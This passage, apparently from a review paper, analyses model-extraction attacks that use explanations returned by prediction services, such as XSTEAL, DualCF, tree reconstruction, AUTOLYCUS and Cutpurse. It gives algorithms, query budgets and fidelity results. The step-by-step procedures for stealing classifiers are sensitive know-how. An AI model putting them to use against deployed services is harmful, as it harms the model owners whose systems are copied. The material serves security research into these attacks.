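In the bottom row, the explanation means something other than what the attack assumes. The misleading rule marks the first 10% of words in every positive review and the next 10% in every negative one, so the marks reveal the label but not how the target reached it. Aligning attention with the marked words led to a loss of 8.7 points, while predicting them led to a loss of 0.2. The 0.2 figure comes from a larger training set, which could account for part of the difference. But an LSTM with attention lost about ten points under alignment with both 1,000 and 2,000 reviews, and only 0.3 with a second output at both 4,000 and 8,000.

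In the LSTM column, learning to predict randomly chosen words raised fidelity by 4.7 points, more than learning to predict the words DeepLIFT chose. Most of the gain from a second output can therefore come from simply having a second task, perhaps because it discourages overfitting. Compared with random words, the seven real explainers changed fidelity by −1.0 to +3.7 points. Oksuz and colleagues report no such control for DTMEA, so part of its 9.25-point gain on CIFAR-10 might remain if the adversary shuffled the maps among the images.

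A second output also needs more data than alignment does. In a separate test that used labels and highlighted words from people, alignment added 6.0 points with 600 reviews, while the second output subtracted 0.3. With 1,200 reviews, alignment added 2.9 points and the second output added 1.4. An adversary who can make only a few queries may therefore do better by guessing an explainer, if the guess is good.

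In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) give the surrogate a partly learned explainer, which combines the surrogate's many attention maps using weights adjusted during training. They used this explainer whether the target returned attention maps or gradients, but they cut the weight of the explanation loss from 5 to 0.2 when the target used a gradient-based method, because smaller values worked better. This is consistent with an adjustable explainer only partly making up for a mismatch between explanation methods.

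An adversary who doesn't need to name the method still depends on its settings. In Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model read one answer from a question-answering model and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Adding the highest-ranked sentence from an attribution method raised the share of exact matches by 10 to 17 points across three models. Adding the highest-ranked word or short phrase changed it by about a point at most. The attribution method was the same in both cases, and only the unit it scored differed. Hong and Roth did not extract a model in this test, and their predictor had access to the explanation during each prediction.

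### XSTEAL

Nimase and colleagues designed XSTEAL for a service that returns only a label for each graph and a yes-or-no mask that marks its important nodes or edges. The adversary uses the mask to look for *boundary pairs*, which are pairs of graphs that differ by a few edges but receive different labels. These pairs give the surrogate information about where the target changes its prediction. The surrogate never learns to reproduce the mask itself.

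The adversary starts the search with the graphs it already has. It removes each edge of a graph in turn and queries the target for a label. If a removal changes the label, the adversary has a boundary pair. This stage uses no explanations.

If it yields too few pairs, the adversary turns to the remaining graphs and estimates how much each possible edit would push the target towards another label. To *flip* an edge means to remove it if it exists and add it if it doesn't. For a candidate edge $e$, the adversary makes $n$ random variants $G_m$ of the graph and queries each with and without $e$ flipped. The estimated sensitivity is

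$$\hat g_e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[y(G_m\oplus e)\neq y_0]-\mathbb{1}[y(G_m)\neq y_0]\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the original graph's label, $G_m\oplus e$ is the variant with $e$ flipped, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three of five variants have a new label after the flip and one had a new label before it. The sensitivity is then $(3-1)/5=0.4$. The adversary flips the three edges with the highest positive sensitivities and queries the result. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a limit of ten rounds or 20 edits.

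The mask reduces the number of edges to test. In Nimase and colleagues' example, a molecule has 18 nodes and therefore 153 possible edges. The mask marks five nodes with three neighbours each. The 40 candidates are the 10 possible edges among the marked nodes, 15 edges from marked nodes to their neighbours, 5 edges carried over from the previous round and 10 random ones. With five variants per edge and two queries per variant, one round takes about 400 queries instead of 1,530.

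The reduction in the experiments was probably smaller. Nimase and colleagues' masks marked everything above the median importance score, which would select about nine of the 18 nodes rather than five. By the same arithmetic, that leaves 78 candidates, about half of the 153.

Five variants are also too few for a reliable estimate. Nimase and colleagues prove that with $n$ variants, the error is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2/s)/n}$ with probability $1-s$. For five variants and 95% confidence, this bound is 1.21, on a scale from −1 to 1. A bound below 0.2 would take 185 variants per edge. In practice, the search relies on the query at the end of each round, which shows whether the label has changed.

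### Fidelity under two explainers

The next table gives fidelity in percent when the target is a graph convolutional network. Random sampling means training on randomly chosen graphs labeled by the target. EGSteal-BB is the stripped-down version of EGSteal that Nimase and colleagues built for comparison.

| Data set | Random sampling | XSTEAL, GNNExplainer | XSTEAL, PGExplainer | EGSteal-BB, GNNExplainer | EGSteal-BB, PGExplainer |
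|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 86.8 | 91.1 | 83.6 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Tox21 | 60.7 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 54.8 | 57.1 |
| NCI1 | 94.3 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 88.9 | 84.8 |
| PTC_FM | 77.4 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| MUTAG | 81.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Synthie | 39.7 | 51.3 | 46.2 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| MNIST, as graphs | 53.4 | 54.9 | 52.0 | 53.8 | 50.2 |
| Letter-low | 68.6 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.4 |

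XSTEAL runs the same code whichever explainer the service uses. Neither of the two explainers is consistently better, and most differences between them are small. On Tox21, the reported percentages all fit a test set of 28 graphs, so the 3.6-point difference amounts to one graph.

Nimase and colleagues argue that a poor explanation makes the search less efficient but not incorrect, because the target itself labels both graphs in every pair. But correct labels don't guarantee high fidelity, since a poor mask can lead the adversary to fewer or less informative pairs. On AIDS, XSTEAL did 3.2 points worse than random sampling when the target used PGExplainer, though those results had a spread of 7.4 points between runs.

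Changing the explainer changed fidelity for GraphSAGE targets, another type of graph network. GNNExplainer was ahead by 14.1 points on Tox21 and behind by 12.8 on NCI1. The results include no measure of spread, so part of these differences may be chance.

An adversary can partly protect itself by mixing random samples into its training data. Spending half of the query budget on random sampling raised fidelity on the AIDS dataset from 83.6% to 88.8% with PGExplainer, but lowered it from 91.1% to 85.1% with GNNExplainer.

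### How much the explanation contributes

XSTEAL's lead over random sampling can't be attributed to explanations, because the two attacks use very different numbers of queries. Nimase and colleagues gave each method 384 training graphs on Tox21. Random sampling needs 384 queries for that. XSTEAL's adversary holds 1,634 graphs with about 18.5 edges each, and the algorithm as printed takes roughly 29,000 queries just to test the removals.

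A fair test would run the same search with randomly chosen candidate edges. Nimase and colleagues tried this, but after a week they had a result only for NCI1, where fidelity was 95.5% with random edges and 96.0% with explanations. The entries for AIDS and Tox21 are blank.

Explanations also had the least to contribute on NCI1. In a preliminary check, 338 of the adversary's 822 NCI1 graphs changed label after a single edge flip. Each of these yields two training graphs, and the attack needed only 574, so the removal stage may have supplied all 574. On Tox21, only 69 graphs changed label, and at least 64% of the training set had to come from the search that uses explanations. Tox21 is therefore the most informative data set for this comparison, but its result is missing.

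The settings Nimase and colleagues list make it hard to accept their view that the slow run is a sign of how much the explanations save. The run without explanations tested about 35 edges per round with three variants each and allowed ten edits, for at most about 840 label queries per graph, compared with about 2,800 for the full attack in their 18-node example. It also spent no time computing explanations. The search may have failed on many more graphs, but we can't tell without a count of queries per pair found.

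In the preliminary check, Nimase and colleagues tried every single-edge flip without an explainer and trained surrogates on the boundary pairs they found. Fidelity was 89.3% on Tox21, the same as XSTEAL with GNNExplainer, and between 1.9 and 4.9 points below it on AIDS, MUTAG, NCI1 and PTC_FM. This brute-force search needs many queries, about 153 for an 18-node graph. These results suggest that most of XSTEAL's fidelity comes from the boundary pairs and that explanations mainly reduce the number of queries needed to find them. However, a later run of the removal stage alone reached only 71.4% on Tox21, so neither figure is very dependable.

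### Checked and trusted hints

EGSteal-BB uses the same masks but, like EGSteal, alters the supposedly irrelevant part of each graph and keeps the old label without querying the target to check it. It did worse than random sampling on four of the eight data sets with GNNExplainer (the paper's text gives five) and on six with PGExplainer.

The contrast suggests that a bad hint wastes queries if the adversary checks it against the target, and puts wrong labels into the training set if the adversary trusts it. This reasoning is sound, but wrong labels don't explain most of EGSteal-BB's losses. When Nimase and colleagues submitted its altered graphs to the target, between 93.3% and 100% of the assigned labels were correct. On PTC_FM all of them were correct, yet EGSteal-BB scored 17.9 points below random sampling. On MUTAG 3.2% were wrong, and it scored 9.1 points above random sampling.

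A more likely cause is a lack of variety in the training set. EGSteal-BB makes two altered copies of each graph. If these copies count towards the fixed training-set size, its 48 graphs on PTC_FM include only 16 originals, while random sampling has 48. The copies add little because they have the same label as the original and differ from it only slightly. The results on Tox21 fit this explanation, since EGSteal-BB with GNNExplainer reached 54.8%, the same as a surrogate trained only on graphs that no single removal can move across the boundary.

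The high share of correct labels also doesn't show that the masks were accurate. On Tox21, only 4.2% of graphs have any single edge flip that changes the label, so a few random edits would nearly always leave the label unchanged. Repeating the test with random masks would show whether the explainer contributed anything.

Whether to check a hint also depends on the query budget. Checking the label of an altered graph takes one query, the same as labelling a new graph, and the surrogate usually learns more from the new graph. Accepting a label without checking it takes no queries. An adversary that has run out of queries or new graphs may reasonably accept a few wrong labels, provided it has tested a sample and knows roughly how many to expect.

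## Attacks that use counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual comes with a label that the adversary can usually trust, or check with one more query. The adversary can also tell from the reply what kind of explanation it is, but may guess wrongly how the service chose this counterfactual from the many inputs that would have changed the prediction.

Services can choose which counterfactuals to return in several ways. The *nearest* counterfactual minimises some distance from the query. A *sparse* one changes few features. *Diverse* generators, such as the widely used DiCE, return several counterfactuals that differ from each other. A *plausible* counterfactual resembles real data or is a real record. A *robust* one keeps its new prediction even if its features shift slightly, so it lies some way past the decision boundary.

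### A threshold example

Suppose a target approves every applicant with a score of at least 5, and the adversary sends a score of 2. The nearest counterfactual is 5, while a robust one that must tolerate a shift of one unit is 6.

An adversary who assumes that 6.0 is the nearest counterfactual puts the threshold at 6, one unit too high. An adversary who uses 6.0 only as a labelled point correctly concludes that the threshold is above 2 and no higher than 6. The surrogate, once trained, will tend to have its threshold midway between points with different labels, here at 4. This is one unit too low, but more labelled points will correct it.

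The table adds a service that returns the nearest real record with the other prediction, assuming its records include scores of 4.5 and 7 and none in between. The last column is for an adversary who also requests the counterfactual of the counterfactual and takes the midpoint of the two counterfactuals.

| Service's choice | Reply to 2 | Reply to that reply | Threshold if assumed nearest | Midpoint of query and reply | Midpoint of the two replies |
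|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 5 | Just below 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Robust, margin of 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Nearest real record | 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.75 |

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, an adversary who assumes the reply is the nearest counterfactual gets 100% fidelity when that is true, 90% against the robust service, and 80% against the service that returns real records. A more cautious adversary, who uses the reply only as a labelled point, gets 85%, 90% and 95% respectively. Caution therefore lowers fidelity by 15 points when the reply is the nearest counterfactual and raises it by 15 when the reply is a real record.

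### Counterfactuals as labelled examples

The simplest attack adds each counterfactual to the surrogate's training set, as Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs did in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020). Each request yields two labelled examples, the query and its counterfactual. In a two-class problem these have opposite labels, so the training set is balanced.

The targets were small neural networks trained on tabular data. With 1,000 queries on Adult, a census data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, fidelity was about 94–95% when the adversary had real records, about 93% when it knew only the distribution of each feature separately, and 84–86% when it drew inputs uniformly at random.

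This attack only needs the counterfactual's label to be correct. It doesn't calculate distances or assume that a counterfactual lies on the boundary. The label could be wrong if the service's search failed, or if the service rounded the counterfactual back across the boundary. With more than two classes, the adversary also needs to know which class the counterfactual belongs to. In any of these cases, the adversary can determine the label with one extra query.

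Aïvodji and colleagues say that the attack works with any counterfactual generator, but they tested only DiCE. Fidelity rose when the service returned more counterfactuals per query, and tended to rise when they tuned DiCE for closer or more diverse ones. Letting DiCE draw on the training data made no consistent difference.

The baseline doesn't show how much the counterfactuals contributed. A surrogate trained on 8,059 labels from Adult, without counterfactuals, reached only 81.3% fidelity and 76.1% accuracy. That accuracy is almost exactly the share of people in Adult who earn $50,000 or less, and the same match appears on a credit-default data set, so the baseline surrogate probably gave the same answer to every input. If so, the attack with uniformly random inputs beat a constant answer by only two to four points.

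### DualCF

Training on queries and counterfactuals together can misplace the surrogate's boundary. The query may be far from the target's boundary while the counterfactual is close to it, so a boundary midway between them is too close to the query. In the threshold example, the nearest counterfactual gives a surrogate threshold of 3.5.

Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, correct this by sending each counterfactual back to the service and requesting a counterfactual for it. They then train the surrogate on the two counterfactuals, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary at similar distances, and leave out the original query. A variant, DualCFX, keeps the query as well. With few queries, both methods achieved higher fidelity than attacks that used labels alone or labels with single counterfactuals, but the gaps narrowed with more queries.

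An attacker using DualCF doesn't need to know how far past the boundary the service places its counterfactuals, provided that the distance is the same on both sides. With a margin of one unit, the replies are 6 and 4, and their midpoint is still 5. If the service gave robust counterfactuals to refused applicants and nearest ones to approved applicants, the replies would be 6 and just below 5, and the midpoint would be about 5.5. The attack would not work if the service explained only refusals, as a lender might.

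Wang and colleagues tested part of this by varying how confident the target had to be in a counterfactual's new class. Raising the required probability from 0.6 to 0.9 made little difference to fidelity on five data sets. They suggest that neural networks become very confident just past the boundary, so even the stricter counterfactuals were close to it. The symmetry of the two replies could also explain the result. Repeating the test on an attack that uses single counterfactuals would help distinguish the two explanations.

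The choice of distance mattered more. On the three real data sets, Euclidean distance gave higher fidelity than the sum of absolute changes when queries were few. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the sparse counterfactuals that the sum of absolute changes produces. Their printed formulas for the two distances are swapped, presumably by mistake. If their code had the same error, the sum of absolute changes gave the higher fidelity.

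### Exact extraction of linear models

Other attacks depend on the counterfactual being the nearest one to the query. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that a single nearest counterfactual reveals the whole boundary of a linear classifier if the distance measure is smooth, as Euclidean distance is. In the Euclidean case, the shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change from query to counterfactual is parallel to the weight vector.

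In the running example, $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2+0.5$, a positive score means approval. The service refuses the input $(1,3)$, and its nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance is about $(1.58,2.62)$. The change, $(0.58,-0.38)$, is proportional to the weights $(3,-2)$, and the counterfactual fixes the boundary's position because it lies on the boundary.

If the service minimises the sum of absolute changes instead, it changes only the feature with the largest weight and returns $(1.83,3)$. An adversary who assumes Euclidean distance concludes that $x_2$ doesn't matter and builds a surrogate that approves everyone with $x_1\geq1.83$. With the features distributed as before, this surrogate's fidelity is about 86%, compared with 76% for one that refuses everyone.

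Otto and colleagues give a slower procedure for distances of this kind. It collects points on the boundary and solves for the plane through them, using $p+1$ counterfactual queries for $p$ features. In the example, one more query at $(1,1)$ returns $(0.5,1)$, and the line through the two counterfactuals is the exact boundary. The procedure uses the distance measure only to resolve ties between equally near counterfactuals, so an adversary who doesn't know the measure can use the procedure from the start. With 20 features, it takes 21 counterfactual queries instead of one, with no loss of fidelity.

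Robust counterfactuals interfere with a different step, locating the boundary. Under Euclidean distance they still reveal the direction of the weights, but they do not lie on the boundary. If the service requires a counterfactual to tolerate shifts of up to 0.5 in any direction, the one it returns has a score of about 1.8 instead of 0. An adversary who mistakes it for the nearest counterfactual builds the surrogate $3x_1-2x_2-1.3$, which has the right weights but the wrong intercept, and about 87% fidelity.

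Otto and colleagues find that robust counterfactuals require one label query for each counterfactual query, assuming that the adversary knows the robustness radius and can subtract it. An adversary who doesn't know the radius can still succeed if the service explains both refusals and approvals, because the radius shifts the two kinds of counterfactual in opposite directions. One of each gives two equations for two unknowns, the constant and the radius.

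If the service explains only refusals, the adversary can search for the boundary with label queries. In the threshold example, it knows that the target refuses 2 and approves 6, so it queries 4, then 5, and keeps halving the interval. Ten queries locate the threshold to within 0.004. A single query at 5.9, which the target also approves, would show that 6 is not the nearest counterfactual.

The proofs also require continuous, unrestricted features and an exact counterfactual search. If the service never changes some features, such as age, an attacker using a single reply would wrongly infer that their weights are zero. The slower procedure still works, because those counterfactuals are on the boundary. If the service uses a heuristic search that stops short of the best solution, the replies may be off the boundary by varying amounts, and the equations give the wrong plane. The attacker could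 fix this by searching for the boundary between each query and its counterfactual, which would take about ten label queries per counterfactual.

### Curved boundaries

When the decision boundary is curved, the nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance gives an attacker only the boundary's tangent plane at that point. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, study how well $n$ such planes approximate a target whose approved region is smooth and convex. The share of uniformly random inputs on which the surrogate and target disagree shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 11 features, halving the disagreement takes 32 times as many queries.

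The calculation depends on the line from query to counterfactual meeting the boundary at a right angle. If the service returns sparse counterfactuals and the adversary assumes they are the closest ones in Euclidean distance, the planes tilt the wrong way and cut off parts of the approved region. More queries of the same kind would cut off more of that region.

### Exact extraction of decision trees

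Each split in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree's decision boundaries are flat and easy to describe. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents the Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA), which uses nearest counterfactuals to recover these boundaries exactly. TRA also works on random forests, because a single large tree can make the same predictions as a forest.

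TRA starts with a box that contains every possible input. It queries the box's centre and requests the nearest counterfactual inside the box. Each feature that differs between the two gives a threshold, and the attack splits the box there. For example, if the centre is $(0.5,0.5)$ and the counterfactual is $(0.5,0.4)$, the target must have a split at $x_2=0.4$. TRA repeats this in each new box until the service finds no counterfactual there, which means that every input in the box has the same label. Once every box has a single label, the surrogate matches the target on every input.

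The attack doesn't need to know which of the usual distances the service minimises. Under either Euclidean distance or the sum of absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual changes a feature only as far as a threshold. But TRA makes three other demands on the service, and each supports a different step:

- **The counterfactual must be the nearest.** Otherwise the split may not fall on one of the target's thresholds. The attack then needs extra splits and may never reach the exact value.
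- **The search must be complete.** If the service reports no counterfactual because its search missed one, TRA gives the whole box a single label, and part of the surrogate is wrong.
- **The caller must be able to restrict the search to a box.** Otherwise the reply may lie outside the box and reveal nothing about the thresholds within it.

Robust counterfactuals can break the first two together. Suppose scores run from 0 to 8, the threshold is 5, and the service requires counterfactuals to clear the threshold by one unit. A query at 4 returns a counterfactual at 6, so TRA splits at 6. The service finds no counterfactual below 6 with enough margin, so the attack labels the whole interval below 6 as refused. The surrogate therefore mislabels scores from 5 to 6, although it is supposed to match the target everywhere.

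Khouna and colleagues tested TRA with OCEAN, a generator that finds optimal counterfactuals by integer programming. On random forests of 5 to 100 trees trained on COMPAS, TRA reached 100% fidelity in an average of 74 to 148 queries. COMPAS was an easy case because it has only five features, three of them binary. In the worst case, extracting a target with 20 thresholds takes 241 queries if the thresholds are spread evenly over two features and 118,097 if they are spread evenly over ten.

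### Changing the generator under a fixed attack

Dissanayake and Dutta provide the most direct evidence on how the same attack performs against different counterfactual generators. Their attack, Counterfactual Clamping, is designed for services that explain only refusals. It assumes that counterfactuals lie near the decision boundary, but not that each is the nearest possible counterfactual to its input.

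The attack trains the surrogate on ordinary queries in the usual way. For counterfactuals it clamps the loss, penalising the surrogate only if its probability of approval is below 0.5. In the threshold example, a counterfactual at 6 is therefore compatible with any surrogate threshold up to 6. Ordinary training would also push the surrogate to be confident at 6, which pulls its threshold down towards the query. Dissanayake and Dutta also tried forcing the surrogate's probability to exactly 0.5 at each counterfactual, which treats every counterfactual as lying on the boundary, but this did worse than clamping.

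They then compared clamping with the labelled-example attack under six generators, using a neural network trained on HELOC, a data set of home-equity credit applications. The table gives fidelity in percent after 200 queries, on real test inputs and on inputs drawn uniformly at random.

| Generator | Labelled examples, test | Clamping, test | Labelled examples, uniform | Clamping, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
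| Nearest, Euclidean distance | 93 | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| Sparse, sum of absolute changes | 94 | 96 | 91 | 95 |
| DiCE with four features fixed | 95 | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| Nearest real record | 94 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Robust (ROAR) | 93 | 95 | 92 | 92 |
| Plausible (C-CHVAE) | 78 | 82 | 85 | 78 |

Each attack's fidelity on test inputs varied by no more than two points across five of the six generators, so the adversary would have lost little by not knowing which of the five the service used. Test fidelity was at least 13 points lower with the sixth, C-CHVAE, which uses a neural network to generate realistic inputs, than with any other generator.

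Correct labels are enough to make the labelled-example attack valid, but not enough to make it work well. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were often deep inside the approved region, but so were those of most other generators. C-CHVAE's may also have been too similar to each other to show where the rest of the boundary lies. On uniform inputs, increasing the queries from 100 to 200 lowered fidelity from 90% to 85% for labelled examples and from 89% to 78% for clamping. Random errors normally shrink with more data, so the drop looks like a systematic bias.

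The difference between the two attacks within a row shows how the near-boundary assumption affects the results for a given generator. With Euclidean nearest counterfactuals, the assumption added three points on test inputs and two on uniform ones. With C-CHVAE, it added four points on test inputs but lowered the result by seven on uniform ones. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

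Khouna and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tree-based targets. In both the labelled-example attack and DualCF, DiCE's approximate counterfactuals usually gave higher fidelity than OCEAN's optimal ones for the same number of queries. They suggest that DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied and less concentrated at the boundary. On the COMPAS forests, this advantage was gone after 3,000 queries, when DualCF had 98–99% test fidelity with DiCE and 100% with OCEAN, and the labelled-example attack had 100% with both.

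Optimal counterfactuals therefore helped mainly when the attack used their optimality, as TRA does. However, the gap between TRA's 74 to 148 queries and the 3,000 given to the other attacks overstates the value of knowing the generator. The 3,000 was a fixed budget rather than the minimum needed, and TRA also chose its own queries and restricted each search to a box.

None of these experiments compares an adversary who knows the generator with one who guesses wrong. For ROAR, such a comparison would mean running one attack that corrects for the robustness margin and another that assumes there is none. For TRA, it would mean replacing OCEAN with DiCE and counting the mislabeled boxes.

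## Whether the service's explanation is needed at all

An adversary does not need to know how the service explains its predictions if it can produce an equally useful signal itself. In a 2026 study of one family of attacks on tabular data, the adversary's own signal worked about as well as the service's. However, those attacks use only a small part of each explanation, and other attacks use parts that are much harder to replace.

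### AUTOLYCUS

In *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday use LIME or SHAP explanations to decide which inputs to query next. The targets are simple classifiers such as decision trees and logistic regressions.

The adversary starts with a few real inputs from each class, known as seeds. It queries a seed and picks the features with the largest scores in the explanation, usually the top three. For each of these features, it makes two new inputs, one with a lower value and one with a higher value, and leaves everything else unchanged. It adds the new inputs to a queue, then queries and expands them in turn until its budget runs out. Finally, it trains a surrogate on all the labelled inputs.

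LIME and SHAP differ in what they reveal about how far to move a feature. A SHAP reply contains only scores, so the adversary chooses the step size from the feature's scale in its auxiliary data. LIME's default settings for tables divide each continuous feature into bins, and the reply gives a weight for the bin that contains the input, for example +0.2 for an income between £30,000 and £45,000. The adversary then moves the feature just past either edge of the bin. It needs to see whether the reply contains bins (level 1 on the ladder of knowledge), but not to know how the service chose them.

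In their later review, Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack closely copied a logistic regression for breast cancer diagnosis with 100 queries. It did worse on complex trees, which required more varied auxiliary data, and pixel-level explanations did not help with images. The published figures are somewhat optimistic because the original experiments trained several surrogates for each attack and reported the one that agreed best with the target on the evaluation data. The experiments also tested the attack as a whole, so they can't show how much of its success came from the explanations.

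### Ranked features and random features

In *Cutpurse*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues separately removed two things that AUTOLYCUS takes from an explanation, the ranking of the features and the bin edges, while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. They used six data sets and five kinds of target, for 30 combinations in all: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each combination, they retrained the target on ten different splits of the data and gave the competing attacks the same seeds and budget.

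To test the ranking, they replaced the top three features with three chosen at random. The ranking made almost no difference on average. Using it instead of random features changed fidelity by −0.16 points with SHAP (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35) and by −0.64 points with LIME (−2.53 to +1.18).

The next table gives the effect on each data set, in percentage points, averaged over the five kinds of target. Crop matches soil and weather measurements to crops, and Pendigits contains digits written with an electronic pen. Breast contains tumour measurements, Nursery contains applications to nursery schools, and Mushroom separates edible from poisonous mushrooms. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for Breast.

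| Data set | Features (continuous) | Classes | SHAP ranking | LIME ranking | LIME bin edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 7 (7) | 17 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +28.3 |
| Pendigits | 16 (16) | 10 | +0.2 | −2.9 | +7.5 |
| Breast | 30 (30) | 2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Adult | 11 (3) | 2 | +1.0 | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| Nursery | 8 (0) | 3 | −4.9 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Mushroom | 21 (0) | 2 | +2.6 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| All | | | −0.16 | −0.64 | +6.66 |

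Results for individual targets varied much more. The SHAP ranking added 9.8 points on the Mushroom decision tree and subtracted 11.2 on the Mushroom logistic regression, while the effect of the LIME ranking ranged from −15.4 to +7.7. Magara and colleagues found no rule that predicts which targets benefit.

Knowing which of the two methods the service runs wouldn't have helped predict it either. The SHAP and LIME rankings moved fidelity in the same direction in only 13 of the 30 combinations, no better than chance. The clearest agreement was on the Mushroom decision tree and random forest, where both rankings raised fidelity by 5 to 10 points. That suggests the benefit there came from the targets rather than from a particular explainer, perhaps because a few of the 21 features decide most predictions.

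A likely reason for the poor average is that ranking focuses queries on the most important features at the expense of covering the rest. If the same three features rank highest at every step, the adversary varies only those three around each seed, and the surrogate learns about the others only from differences between seeds. Random choice uses some queries on unimportant features but eventually varies every feature.

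Using the wrong explainer can hurt this attack only if that explainer's ranking is worse than a random one. Even the right explainer's ranking was worse than random on many targets.

### Why bin edges helped

The second test kept LIME's ranking and removed its bin edges. One version of the attack moved each feature one unit past the edges of its bin, and the other moved each feature one unit up or down from its current value. Using the edges added 6.66 points on average, with an interval from 2.70 to 11.14. The largest gain was 40.9 points, on the Crop logistic regression.

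Suppose a lender approves incomes of at least £40,000 and measures income in thousands. It refuses an applicant with an income of 33, which falls in LIME's bin from 30 to 45. If the adversary knows the bin's edges, it queries 29 and 46. The lender refuses the first and approves the second, so the adversary learns that the threshold is above 33 and no higher than 46. If the adversary doesn't know the edges, it queries 32 and 34. The lender refuses both, so the adversary learns only that the threshold is above 34.

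The edges helped in this example because they produced a longer step that suited the scale of the feature. They did not mark the lender's threshold. By default, LIME puts its edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the background data, which here are 20, 30 and 45. It computes them from the applicants in that data without using the model, so they would stay the same if the lender raised its threshold to £60,000.

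The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the edges from the effect of longer steps, because the version without edges always moved by one unit. An adversary that scaled its steps to each feature's spread might have gained much of the 6.66 points without edges.

The average also depends heavily on the Crop data set, without which the mean gain falls to 2.3 points. The 30 combinations share six data sets, so they are not 30 independent results. On Nursery and Mushroom, which have only categorical features, the edges have no real meaning because the categories were coded as integers, and the quartiles of those codes depend on the arbitrary order of the numbering.

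### Bin edges from the adversary's own data

If the edges are quartiles of the background data, an adversary with similar data can compute them itself. Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations in which the service's edges had clearly helped. They compared the edges the service would return, computed from the target's training data, with edges computed from the adversary's auxiliary data, which was a tenth of the whole data set.

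The adversary's edges did slightly better, by 0.71 points on average, with an interval from −0.01 to +1.51. The service's edges never led by more than 1.1 points. This result is more convincing because the combinations were chosen from those in which the service's edges had performed well, which should favour the service's edges.

Far less data was also enough. The table shows how much edges computed from different amounts of data raised fidelity over the attack without edges.

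| Target | Service's edges | 1 input per class | 2 per class | 5 per class | All auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, logistic regression | +40.9 | +40.7 | +43.9 | +42.8 | +41.9 |
| Crop, decision tree | +38.0 | +38.2 | +38.2 | +37.3 | +36.8 |
| Crop, nearest neighbours | +15.2 | +10.9 | +16.4 | +15.9 | +17.7 |
| Pendigits, logistic regression | +18.6 | +12.9 | +15.4 | +16.6 | +20.1 |
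| Breast, naive Bayes | +11.2 | +6.0 | +10.9 | +11.9 | +11.9 |

One input per class means 17 inputs for Crop. A lower quartile estimated from 17 random inputs typically lies between the 15th and 35th percentiles of the full data. This estimate is rough, but the attack only needs values that are reasonably spread out, so the seeds that start the attack can also supply the edges.

The adversary did worse when it tried to save data by recomputing the edges during the attack from all the inputs it had queried so far. The attack concentrates its queries near the target's decision boundaries, so these inputs no longer resembled ordinary data and the quartiles shifted.

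### A discretizer that uses labels

LIME can also use labels to compute its edges. Its *entropy discretizer* fits a small decision tree to each feature and puts the edges where the tree splits. These edges could reveal something about the target that quartiles don't.

Magara and colleagues let the adversary imitate this discretizer, using the target's predictions on two inputs per class as labels. In the seven combinations where the service's entropy edges helped, the adversary's version did about as well, ranging from 3.7 points worse to 2.7 points better.

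Comparing these results with the earlier ones gives a rare measurement of how a wrong guess about an explainer's settings affects the adversary's gain. Suppose the service uses the entropy discretizer, but the adversary assumes quartiles and computes its own from two inputs per class. Those quartiles produced a larger gain than the service's entropy edges in all seven combinations. The gain was 43.9 points compared with 20.3 on the Crop logistic regression, and 9.3 compared with 7.4 on the Pendigits decision tree. The figures come from separate experiments, so the smaller differences may not be reliable, but nothing suggests that the wrong guess would have reduced the adversary's gain.

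### When the adversary's data miss some classes

The substitute works less well if the adversary's data cover only part of the target's task. When the adversary had data for 11 of the 17 crops or seven of the ten digits, the service's edges did 1.18 points better than the adversary's own. With data for only six crops or four digits, the service's edges did better on all eight targets tested, by 5.41 points on average and by 10.5 points on the Pendigits decision tree.

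Even then, the adversary's own edges added 20.4 points on average compared with using none. Missing seeds did much more damage than poor edges. With the smaller set of classes, the attack lost 20.2 points when it started from incomplete seeds, but only 1.3 when it kept the full seeds and computed the edges from incomplete data. An adversary in this position would gain more from a few examples of the missing classes than from the service's explanations.

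### An attack with no explanation requests

Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called Cutpurse, that only requests predictions. It has three phases:

1. **Variety.** The adversary creates up to 15 new inputs by mixing the values of two existing inputs or changing some values of one. It discards those too far from any seed and prefers those furthest from the inputs it already has. It expands the new inputs further only if the target's highest class probability is above 0.8.
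2. **Boundary search.** It takes up to ten pairs of seeds with different labels, makes a variant of one input in each pair, and halves the distance between this variant and the other input eight times. Each midpoint is a query.
3. **Traversal.** It expands the collected inputs as AUTOLYCUS does, but with random features and its own quartile edges.

The first two phases are meant to fix two weaknesses of AUTOLYCUS, which explores only the area around its seeds and crosses decision boundaries by accident. These phases use at most 95 queries from a budget of 1,000.

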